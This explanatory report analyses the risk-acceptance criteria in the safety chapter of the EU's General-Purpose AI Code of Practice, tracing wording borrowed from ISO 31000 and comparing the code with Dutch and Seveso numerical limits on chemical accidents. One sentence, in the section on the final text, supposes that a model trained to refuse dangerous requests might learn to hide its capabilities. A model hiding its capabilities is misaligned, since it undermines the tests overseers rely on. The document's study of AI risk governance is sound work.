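# Industrial risk management and the systemic-risk acceptance criteria in the EU's general-purpose AI code

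## The AI Act, the code and the people who wrote it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how companies can comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the European Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, they set criteria for how much risk they accept and go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria. General risk-management standards and chemical plant regulation had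 long included similar rules, and several AI companies had already written their own safety policies. The AI Act gave the code's drafters little guidance on how to use these earlier rules and policies.

### What Article 55 requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the four duties are the same in *Amendments made to the AI Act by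 the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk. The term means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses and products that depend on the model.

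Nobody can measure such capabilities directly before a model exists, so the Act uses a proxy. *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider whose model meets that threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue in its notification that the model still falls short of the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

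In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety rules, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The number of providers matters because each one writes its own acceptance criteria. The AI Office can read a dozen sets closely and compare them, which would be much harder with a hundred.

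Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so assessing a risk means estimating both. Article 56, on codes of practice, likewise requires measures for managing systemic risks to be proportionate and to take account of "their severity and probability". Neither article sets a maximum probability for a harm of a given severity. Article 55 requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not contain the word "acceptable". The code's drafters added that word, citing Article 55(1) as the legal basis for the commitment that contains it.

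### Why the EU used a code, and what a signature is worth

EU product-safety law normally leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies with the law. But writing a standard takes much longer than the twelve months the Act allowed before its rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Laura Caroli's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that there was little settled practice to standardise, because AI safety was a young field, few providers had the necessary expertise, and risk-management systems were not yet common among them. The legislators therefore provided for a code, which the preamble to the European Commission's *Third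 Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The Commission says signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers that demonstrate compliance by other means.

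Signing the code does not, however, bring the presumption of conformity that a standard would. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the objectives of the final chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could still find that a signatory had breached Article 55 even if it had followed every measure. Likewise, a company's finding that its model meets the company's own acceptance criteria is evidence for the AI Office to weigh, but it does not settle whether the company has complied with Article 55.

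On 1 August 2025, the Commission published its opinion that the code meets the Act's requirements, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported. In April 2026, the signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

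### The drafters and their drafts

The AI Office selected chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups. It looked for people with expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests, and sought a balance of gender and geography. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three groups produced the Safety and Security chapter.

Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, chaired Working Group 3, on technical mitigation, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake chaired Working Group 4, on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs. Euronews (2024) described Schaake as a former member of the European Parliament and a fellow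 at Stanford. Samwald's group was closest to the acceptance criteria, but whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the safeguards around a model, which Bengio's group covered. The title page of the final chapter lists all nine people.

The drafters published three drafts before the final text. The counts of submissions below come from their opening statement to the third.

| Date | Text | Written feedback behind it |
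|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 427 submissions to the opening consultation |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 354 submissions on the first draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 336 submissions on the second draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | Comments on the third draft, due by 30 March 2025 |

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. The final text came about ten weeks late, a little over three weeks before the rules began to apply on 2 August.

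These counts show roughly how much the drafters had to read, but very little about who persuaded them. About 1,000 stakeholders attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024. By Caroli's figures, model providers made up 4 percent of them, industry 21 percent, and individual experts and academics more than two thirds. Providers also had separate workshops, where Caroli expected the franker exchanges to take place, so their small share of the plenary is a poor guide to their influence. Their own submissions are better evidence of what they wanted.

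Article 56 provides for codes to contain key performance indicators "as appropriate". The second draft included preliminary examples, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third draft had none, and the drafters warned stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. A performance indicator measures how well a provider carries out a commitment and does not set a limit on risk, so the removal of the indicators does not by itself show what the drafters thought about numerical acceptance criteria.

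### The procedure in outline

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at writing and analysing software, and so might help someone carry out a cyberattack. The company has signed the code and wants to sell access to the model in the EU.

A company that signs the code first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risk. The Framework contains the company's acceptance criteria and a justification for them. The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The company therefore sets its criteria before release, but the gap can be as little as two weeks, and it can update the Framework later if it records what it changed and why.

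The company then identifies the risks. These must include cyber offence, whatever the company thinks of its own model, because the code specifies it for every signatory. The company must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios for each risk. For example, a criminal group with modest skills might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and shut down a hospital's computers.

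In the analysis that follows, the company gathers information that does not depend on the model, for example from past incidents or interviews with security specialists. It also tests the model itself, perhaps by having it try to break into practice networks. The company uses both kinds of evidence to model the risk, which means working out how an ability of the model could lead to harm through an attacker's actions and a victim's weaknesses.

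The analysis produces an *estimate* of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. Samwald and colleagues allow several forms, including a single word (such as "moderate" or "critical"), a pair of verbal ratings (such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact), and a pair of numerical ranges (in percent for probability and euros for damage). The company in the example could choose any of them, provided its method is at least state of the art.

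The company then compares the assessed risk with its criteria. A *criterion* is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether an assessed risk is acceptable. In the code, these rules are usually based on *tiers*, which are predefined levels against which the company compares its model. Companies must define tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add other measures, including risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. Companies must use tiers for cyber offence and the other specified risks, but may use a different kind of criterion for any other systemic risk if tiers are unsuitable.

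The company's tiers sort models by capability, and its criterion is the rule it attaches to those tiers. For example, it might define a lower tier, at which the model helps a novice carry out known attacks, and an upper tier, at which the model breaks into well-defended networks without human help. Its criterion might then be that it will release a model at the lower tier only with certain safeguards and will not release a model at the upper tier. When it applies the rule, it has to include a safety margin to allow for error and change. Testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities, and attackers may find a way around a safeguard.

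The estimate and the tier may also have no common unit, because the estimate concerns harm in the world while the company may define the tier purely by what the model can do. In that case the company has to explain why a model below the tier poses an acceptable risk, as the code requires.

If the model fails the comparison, the company must mitigate the risk. It could train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict access to vetted customers, or better protect the model against theft. It then repeats the assessment, starting from identification.

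In the last step, the company decides whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model, which it may do only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict its availability, and it may have to withdraw or recall a model already on the market. A model that meets the criteria at the first comparison reaches this decision without a second round. In either case, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its conclusion and lists the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

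The code itself has four steps, because it treats estimation as part of analysis and describes mitigation together with reassessment. The order is close to that of ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. Neither the order nor the Act supplies the criterion for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and the drafters had no agreed value to look up. Caroli remarked of the first draft that in aviation, energy and telecoms intolerable levels of risk are "known, measurable, and widely accepted", whereas frontier AI was still too recent for that. The drafters had to decide whether to state the limit in words or in numbers, and whether a regulator or a company should set it.

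## How the ISO 31000 process entered the drafts

The drafters drew on existing standards for the procedure around that limit. Several sentences in the second draft of the code follow ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management from the International Organization for Standardization, almost word for word. ISO 31000 leaves every organisation to decide how much risk it will take. That is reasonable for a company managing risks to its own business, but harder to defend for an AI company whose models mainly endanger other people. Borrowing from the guide therefore raises the question of who should set the limit.

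### The steps of ISO 31000

ISO's *Risk management* (2018) is the second edition of ISO 31000. It gives guidelines, phrased with "should", for managing any type of risk in any organisation. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and notes that the effect can be positive, negative or both. Under this definition, the chance that demand for a product will double and the chance that the factory will burn down are both risks.

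Suppose a company wants to store industrial solvents in a warehouse beside a river. Under ISO 31000, it first decides what its risk management will cover and examines its circumstances, including the law, its contracts and its neighbours' expectations. It then sets its risk criteria under clause 6.3.4, specifying how much risk it may take, and of what type, "relative to objectives", and how it will judge a risk's significance. It might accept a small spill every ten years but not one that closes the site permanently.

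ISO 31000 says these criteria should reflect the organisation's values, objectives and resources, and take account of its obligations and the views of stakeholders. The organisation also has to decide, among other things, how it will measure likelihood and consequences and how it will account for several risks that occur together. ISO 31000 does not suggest a value for the limit. The organisation should have its criteria ready when the assessment begins, but keep reviewing them, and it may amend them.

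Clause 6.4 divides risk assessment into three steps. In the first, *identification*, the company looks for risks that might help or hinder its objectives, whether or not it controls their sources. A flood, for example, belongs on the list even though the company can't control the river. ISO also advises organisations to consider the limits of their knowledge and the biases of the people doing the work.

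In *analysis*, the company tries to understand each risk and, where appropriate, how large it is. It would ask how floodwater could reach the drums, how likely that is, how much solvent would escape and how well the existing flood wall would hold. It may answer in words, numbers or both. ISO warns that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining several techniques in such cases. Many of the systemic risks in the code are highly uncertain and could have severe consequences.

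In *evaluation*, the company compares the results of its analysis with its criteria to find out where it needs to do more. ISO lists five possible decisions: to do nothing further, consider treating the risk, analyse it further, keep existing controls or reconsider objectives.

If the company decides to act, it moves on to *treatment* (clause 6.5). It could avoid the risk by abandoning the warehouse, or remove the source of the risk, for example by storing something harmless. It could also make a spill less likely, limit the damage from one, or share the risk by buying insurance. ISO also allows an organisation to retain a risk "by informed decision", and even to take or increase a risk "in order to pursue an opportunity".

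Under ISO 31000, an organisation chooses a treatment for a risk, carries it out, assesses how well it worked and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it treats the risk again. If no available treatment reduces the risk enough, the organisation should record the risk and keep it under review, but the clause does not require it to stop the activity.

Alongside these steps, the organisation consults the people affected, monitors results and reports on them. ISO intends the reports mainly to help managers and those who oversee them, and also to support the organisation's dealings with stakeholders.

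### Matching sentences in the second draft

The clearest traces of ISO 31000 are in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024). Its part on risk assessment opens with a definition and two sentences on how companies should carry it out. Clause 6.4.1 of ISO 31000 has the same three elements in the same order. The draft's commitments on analysis and evaluation and its list of risk sources contain more matches.

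| Subject | ISO | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| How to conduct the assessment | "systematically, iteratively and collaboratively" | "systematically, iteratively, and collaboratively" |
| What information to use | "best available information, supplemented by further enquiry as necessary" | "best available information and rigorous techniques, supplemented by further enquiry as necessary" |
| How deep the analysis goes | "varying degrees of detail and complexity" | "varying degrees of detail and complexity" |
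| Which techniques to use | "qualitative, quantitative or a combination of these" | "qualitative, quantitative, or a combination of these" |
| What evaluation involves | "comparing the results of the risk analysis with the established risk criteria" | "comparing the results of risk analysis" to "pre-defined risk tiers" |
| What a source of risk is | an element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk" | elements that "alone or in combination give rise to risks" |

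Two groups of experts are very unlikely to independently write "supplemented by further enquiry as necessary" at the same point in the same paragraph. They might independently divide risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, because those terms are common.

In ISO 31000, the depth of an analysis depends on its purpose, the information available and the organisation's resources. In Measure 8.1 of the second draft, the drafters kept the beginning of that sentence but made depth depend on the risk the model may pose. A company would therefore have had to justify a thin analysis by arguing that the risk was small, whereas under ISO it could point to a small budget. The drafters wanted simpler ways for small companies to comply, but dealt with these separately.

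Measure 8.1 also contained a requirement with no counterpart in ISO's clause. Companies had to use state-of-the-art techniques, which they could draw from existing standards or recognised best practice only if those methods fitted the AI Act's definitions, reasoning and aims. The drafters repeated this condition in the next measure, on estimating risk. They evidently thought that a respectable risk-management standard might not align with the Act, and did not want companies to rely on one that didn't.

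Commitment 7, on identification, follows ISO less closely. Companies had to include a list of systemic risks selected by the drafters, whereas ISO leaves the list to the organisation. The drafters invited companies to consult outside experts, civil society, academics and governments when looking for further risks, in keeping with ISO's emphasis on stakeholders. They also told companies to develop risk tiers for each risk they identified. ISO puts the criteria before identification, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the risks to which they will apply. A company could still prepare its criteria for the selected risks in advance, but if it discovered a further risk while assessing a model, it would have to write the criterion for that risk when it already knew something about the model.

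In a note on Commitments 7 to 9, the drafters said their primary goal was to make the measures "align closely with existing standards in risk management". They also wanted to avoid a process too fixed to suit the peculiarities of general-purpose AI models. Their legal basis was Article 56(1) of the AI Act, which requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and they understood these to include the work of standard-setting organisations.

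However, neither the note nor the risk-assessment commitments in the second draft, the third draft or the final text name ISO 31000. The drafters were willing to name ISO standards, since the second and third drafts both cite ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, in their commitments on protecting models against theft. The evidence for ISO 31000 is therefore the drafters' stated aim of following standards of its kind and the matching sentences. Together these make it close to certain that the wording originated in ISO 31000, though the drafters may have taken it from another document that repeats the standard.

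The drafters also borrowed little from ISO 31000, taking their outline from general risk management and filling it with methods from AI research. Commitments 7 to 9 fill little more than a page of the second draft, while Commitment 10, on collecting evidence, runs to about eight. Commitment 10 covers matters such as benchmarks, adversarial testing and drawing out a model's full abilities, and little of it resembles ISO 31000.

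### What survived into the final text

The most visible change came in March 2025, when the drafters renamed "risk evaluation" as "systemic risk acceptance determination". In a note to the third draft, which the European Commission published, they said they wanted to avoid confusion with other kinds of evaluation. AI researchers normally use "evaluation" for a test of a model. In the second draft, the commitment on "risk evaluation" came immediately before pages of rules on "model evaluations", and a reader could easily have confused the two. Nothing in the note suggests that the drafters disagreed with ISO's approach.

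The new name nevertheless fits a narrower task than evaluation in ISO 31000, which shows where the organisation needs to act and can lead to any of five decisions. Under ISO 31000, organisations judge whether a risk is acceptable only in the treatment clause, and only for the risk that remains after treatment. The drafters moved that judgement earlier, into the comparison itself. Commitment 9 of the second draft already required companies to assess, "at a minimum", whether the level of risk was acceptable. The third draft merged this commitment with a separate one on development and deployment decisions, so a comparison that ISO designed to inform managers now led directly to a decision on whether to go ahead.

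The drafters kept the loop after mitigation through all the changes and made it longer. In the second draft, a company that had halted a model could resume after adding safeguards and carrying out "any necessary risk assessments". The third draft specified another round of analysis and acceptance determination. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues had the company return to an earlier step, risk identification. ISO gives a good reason for this, although the drafters did not cite it. Treatment can introduce new risks, which a company could miss if it only repeated the analysis of its old list. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests might also teach it to hide what it can do, which would make later tests less reliable.

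ISO 31000's sequence of steps survived the drafting better than its wording. The third draft dropped the sentence beginning "systematically, iteratively, and collaboratively" and changed "detail and complexity" to "depth and intensity". In the final text, "varying degrees of breadth and depth" applies only to gathering information that does not depend on the model. Little in the final measures suggests a connection with ISO 31000 apart from the order of the steps.

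The final text's glossary, however, contains ISO wording that the third draft's glossary lacked. ISO defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Samwald and colleagues define systemic risk management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". They also define a systemic risk source as a factor that might give rise to systemic risk "alone or in combination with other factors", which is also very close to ISO's wording. The drafters therefore returned to the standard's vocabulary in the last round, when they needed precise definitions.

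Other similarities are weaker evidence. ISO tells organisations to name "risk owners", provide people and money for risk management, and pay attention to culture. The final code has measures on risk ownership, resources and a "healthy risk culture". Large companies in many industries have similar arrangements, so the drafters could have taken them from a bank's risk manual as easily as from ISO 31000.

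A company cannot satisfy the final code just by following ISO 31000. According to one recital, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards", but only to the extent that those standards cover what the chapter requires. The code often requires methods that are at least "state of the art", and the drafters tightened the definition of that term in the last round. In the third draft, a method could qualify through industry consensus, including industry standards. The final text defines the term as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". ISO 31000, a general guide from 2018, can help a company organise its work, but it could hardly meet that definition on its own.

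### Whose objectives count

The main objection to using ISO 31000 under the AI Act is that the standard defines risk in terms of the organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it in terms of harm to anyone. ISO 31000 describes the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value".

A flood at the solvent warehouse could carry solvent into the wells of a village downstream. If the company has good insurance, the spill might hardly affect its objectives, so its remaining risk in ISO's sense could be small even though the villagers' wells would be poisoned. Insurance might compensate them, but it would not make the accident less likely or the water cleaner. An AI company could be in a similar position if criminals used its model to attack hospitals and the company lost little business.

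ISO's options for treating risk reflect its emphasis on objectives, and the drafters adopted only some of these options. Withholding a model corresponds to avoiding the risk. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data removes a source of risk, and training the model to refuse requests makes harm less likely. None of the safety mitigations that Samwald and colleagues list as examples resembles insurance. Signatories also cannot retain an unacceptable risk by informed decision, or record it and proceed.

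The second draft included the idea of taking a risk for the sake of an opportunity. It encouraged companies to consider the potential benefits of releasing a model when they justified the decision to do so, and to take account of benefits that mitigations would destroy. The corresponding measures in the third draft contain neither suggestion. A recital in the final text favours methods that reduce risk without removing useful abilities, such as those that help biomedical research, but this is advice on choosing mitigations and does not allow a model's usefulness to justify accepting its dangers.

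The objection has also come up in the EU's work on standards for other parts of the Act. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its definition of risk. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, argued in a 2024 brief that international AI standards of this kind focus on organisations' objectives. The Act is instead concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, set out to draft a separate risk-management standard, prEN 18228, for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. A different part of the Act regulates those systems, so the standard would not replace the code.

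Product-safety experts have an alternative to ISO 31000 in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises standards writers on safety. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the Act's definition is nearly identical. Harm in the guide means injury to people or damage to property or the environment, so a company cannot reduce a risk by arranging for someone else to bear the cost. Guide 51 also bases tolerable risk on the current values of society, whereas ISO 31000 bases risk criteria on the values of the organisation. On both points, the guide is closer to the Act. Its definition of harm is still too narrow for the code, which also covers damage to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

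Defenders of ISO 31000 can reply that it describes a process, which can use whatever criteria the law supplies. The text gives them considerable support. ISO tells organisations to consider their obligations when they set criteria, and to take account of all of them when they justify a treatment. It also says that decisions should reflect the consequences for people outside the organisation. If the law limited how much solvent the warehouse could release into the river, the company could adopt that limit as its criterion and then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat its risks as before.

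This reply seems right about the sequence of steps. A company can identify and analyze risks without putting its own interests first, and the drafters showed that the process still works without the options that favor those interests. They kept the steps, replaced the company's objectives with the systemic risks in the Act, and required signatories to justify their criteria to the AI Office.

But the reply holds only if the law contains a criterion, and the AI Act does not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. ISO 31000 cannot supply a criterion, because it was written for organisations that choose their own limits. So companies still write the criteria under the code, although they have to justify them in terms of harm to others. Regulators of chemical plants also lacked a criterion, and some of them set numerical limits on fatal accidents.

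## Numerical risk limits in major-hazard industries and their trace in the code

Dutch policy on chemical sites expresses acceptable risk in numbers. For decades, planners deciding how close people may live to hazards such as a tank of toxic gas have used two figures. One is for the risk to each person near a site. The other is for the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, and it is more relevant to the systemic risks in the code.

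### The two Dutch figures

The first figure limits *individual risk*, the chance that an accident kills one particular person. *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, a guide by the law firm Stibbe, describes the Dutch measure as the probability of death for an unprotected person who is always present at a given spot outside the site. Dutch law sets the limit at one in a million a year (10^-6) and bans building homes or schools where the risk is higher.

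TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains that an analyst calculates the risk by multiplying the yearly probability of an accident by the probability that the accident kills the person. Suppose a site stores ammonia. Engineers expect the tank to rupture once in 100,000 years, and they expect a rupture to kill someone at the nearest house one time in twenty, because the wind usually carries the gas elsewhere. The risk from a rupture is 5 × 10^-7 a year, half the limit of 10^-6. The hose that fills the tank might fail ten times as often but kill someone at the house only one time in a hundred, which adds 10^-6. The total of 1.5 × 10^-6 is over the limit. The company could fit a valve that shuts off a leaking hose and recalculate the risk.

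Individual risk at a given spot is the same whether one family lives there or a thousand people do. The second figure therefore deals with *societal risk*, which the Dutch call group risk and count from ten deaths upwards. NIPV's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute, describes the method. An analyst works out how many people each possible accident at a site would kill. An F-N curve then shows, for each number of deaths N, the combined frequency F of all accidents that would kill N people or more.

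A limit on such a curve is called an F-N criterion. The Dutch guide value for chemical sites is 10^-3/N^2 a year, where N is the number of deaths. For ten deaths, that is 10^-5 a year.

| Deaths (N or more) | Guide value per year | Equivalent to once in | Deaths × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^-5 | 100,000 years | 10^-4 |
| 100 | 10^-7 | 10 million years | 10^-5 |
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 1 billion years | 10^-6 |

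The last column falls because the formula squares the number of deaths, which makes the rule much stricter for large accidents. If the formula gave every death equal weight, the column would be constant. An accident that kills 1,000 people, 100 times as many as one that kills ten, has to be 10,000 times as rare.

This aversion to large accidents is a political choice that the Dutch state does not make everywhere. According to the Dutch thesis *How safe is safe enough?*, the cost-benefit analyses behind the country's flood defences give every death the same weight, so 1,000 deaths count 100 times as much as ten.

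The two figures also differ in legal force. The individual-risk limit was binding before the Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024 and remains so. Under the old rules, authorities could depart from the guide value for societal risk if they gave reasons. The national rules now rely on "attention areas" around a site, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people even indoors. Authorities must take societal risk into account when they plan in these areas.

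Provincie Zuid-Holland, the province that contains the port of Rotterdam, still uses the guide value. Its *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) treats societal risk as elevated when it exceeds that value, and calls for a calculation where a building plan could plausibly have that effect. The Dutch therefore enforce a strict limit on the risk of one person's death, but use the guide value for disasters to prompt political judgement. Citing the F-N criterion as a model for AI means relying on the less strict of the two.

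### What EU law leaves to member states

The EU has regulated major chemical accidents since 1982. *The Seveso Directive 2012/18/EU* (2019), by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), traces the law to an accident that forced people from their homes for a long time and badly damaged the surrounding ecosystems. Legislators amended it after further disasters, including those at Bhopal, Toulouse and Enschede. The current version, Seveso III, covers more than 12,000 establishments and sorts them by the amount of dangerous substances they hold.

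Article 13 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) requires member states to take the prevention of major accidents into account in their land-use policies. They must control where new establishments are located, how existing ones change, and what is built nearby. The directive does not set a maximum probability of death, so each member state decides what level of risk is acceptable and whether to express it as a number.

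Some countries do not use numerical risk limits. The Danish review *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* contrasts calculating accident frequencies with a best-practice approach, under which a site must have the safeguards needed to protect the public against its worst-case accident, however rare. *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), from the same Danish work, found that European countries that do use numbers were converging on an individual risk limit of 10^-6 a year. It also found a consensus forming on the Dutch formula for societal risk, a line that starts at 10^-3 for one death and drops by a factor of 100 for each tenfold rise in deaths.

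Agreement on societal risk looks weaker in a wider comparison. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 10^-6 a year in British rules on transporting dangerous substances to 10^-11 a year in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. The Dutch guide value is 10^-9 a year, a frequency at which the Swiss rules already class such an accident as unacceptable.

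The agreement on individual risk may also rest less on analysis than it appears to. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied figures from other industries or countries. A few looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and very few weighed costs against benefits systematically, with shipping the notable exception. An AI regulator that adopted 10^-6 would be following a convention that has been useful to planners but was not derived from the benefits of chemical plants or AI models.

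### What a numerical limit needs

The Dutch system depends on records of how often equipment fails, a site with a boundary, a model of the consequences, and a public body that sets the limit. A regulator who wanted a similar limit for general-purpose AI would have trouble with the first three.

Chemical engineers can draw on experience with many similar tanks, valves and hoses. To help member states plan around Seveso sites, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) set out to compile a database of common accident scenarios and failure frequencies. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents, so estimates must rest mainly on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Attackers,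 unlike faulty equipment, can also study the safeguards and change their methods.

The geographic boundary of a risk limit determines whose risk counts. American nuclear regulators, for instance, look at individuals within one mile of a plant and at the population within 50 miles. An AI model has no comparable surrounding area, so Koessler and colleagues conclude that a limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world. A limit would also need a time period. They suggest twelve months, but the calculation would then leave out a group that took several years to develop a weapon with a model's help.

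The unit to which the limit applies matters just as much. If all 12,000 Seveso establishments sat exactly at the Dutch guide value for ten deaths, Europe would have such an accident about once every eight years on average. A limit for AI could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry, and the same number would allow a different total risk in each case. Splitting the risk by type has a similar effect. American regulators once set three separate limits of 30 × 10^-6 for rocket launches, covering debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 10^-4, roughly the sum.

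AI also complicates the comparison with a world without the model. Criminals attacked hospitals before they had language models, so a limit would usually have to apply to the *increase* in risk from the model. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market, and whether it should also include those that competitors are about to release. If it included competitors' systems, each company could justify taking reckless risks on the grounds that others were taking them too.

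The third requirement is a consequence model. For the ammonia tank, analysts can calculate how the gas spreads, what dose kills and how many people live downwind. Harm from an AI model usually passes through human decisions, which are harder to calculate. Some of it also cannot be counted in deaths, so it would not appear on an F-N curve. The code covers large-scale manipulation, for example, which could include manipulating an election. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could start with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, while they develop measures for the rest. That is a sensible research plan, but until those measures exist, a numerical limit would cover only part of what the AI Act calls systemic risk.

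A public body is the easiest of the four to supply, because the EU already has the AI Office. But Dutch authorities also prescribe the calculation rules and the software, so a company cannot pick the method that makes its site look safest. Under the code, each company chooses its own criteria and its own method of estimation. If the AI Office set a numerical limit without prescribing a method, companies could still meet it by choosing a method that gave low estimates, and the limit would be less strict than it looked. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits create an incentive to produce low estimates, and that a regulator may have to make its own estimates to check them.

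### What the drafters had written

The June 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung is the closest link between these industries and the code. Anderljung later became a vice-chair of Working Group 4. The three reviewed limits in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other fields, and distinguished two kinds of rule for AI. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as the Dutch figures do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company must have additional safeguards.

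They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-euro cyberattack by more than one percentage point. It would work out how attackers could use a model to do that much damage, estimate how capable a model would have to be to raise the chance by one point, and set its capability threshold at that level. Its testers could then compare each new model with a list of abilities, without estimating the probability of an attack every time.

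Their best argument for risk thresholds is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a limit fixed in advance makes that harder. A common unit would also show whether a company was stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. But they thought estimates of AI risk were far too unreliable to decide whether a model goes ahead. In their view, risk thresholds should "inform" such decisions for now and carry more weight if the estimates improve, and regulators would be the most legitimate choice to set the thresholds.

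Koessler and colleagues also wrote that risk thresholds could ensure that measures reflect the severity and probability of risks, as Article 56 of the AI Act requires. At least one future drafter of the code had therefore connected numerical limits with its legal basis before drafting began. He had also advised against letting those limits determine decisions, which counts against the common summary that the drafters simply wanted numerical limits.

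The final code resembles this advice in that it bases tiers on capabilities and treats risk estimates as an optional addition. But the drafters could have taken the idea directly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had already published policies based on capability thresholds, as the paper describes. Some of the vocabulary also matches. The code has acceptance criteria, tiers and a safety margin, while Koessler and colleagues write of "risk acceptance criteria" (ISO 31000 has only "risk criteria"), "risk tiers" and a "margin of safety". But these terms are common in safety engineering, and they are much weaker evidence of borrowing than the long phrases that the second draft shares with ISO 31000.

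After the code was finished, Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment, wrote about the same industries. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) observe that several high-risk industries rely on quantitative thresholds, while AI companies mostly describe theirs in words and rarely connect them to likelihood and severity. They recommend that future standards make this connection and refer to thresholds from other fields where these exist, but they do not propose a figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), from a project chaired by Yoshua Bengio, likewise contrasts AI companies' policies with practice in aviation and nuclear power.

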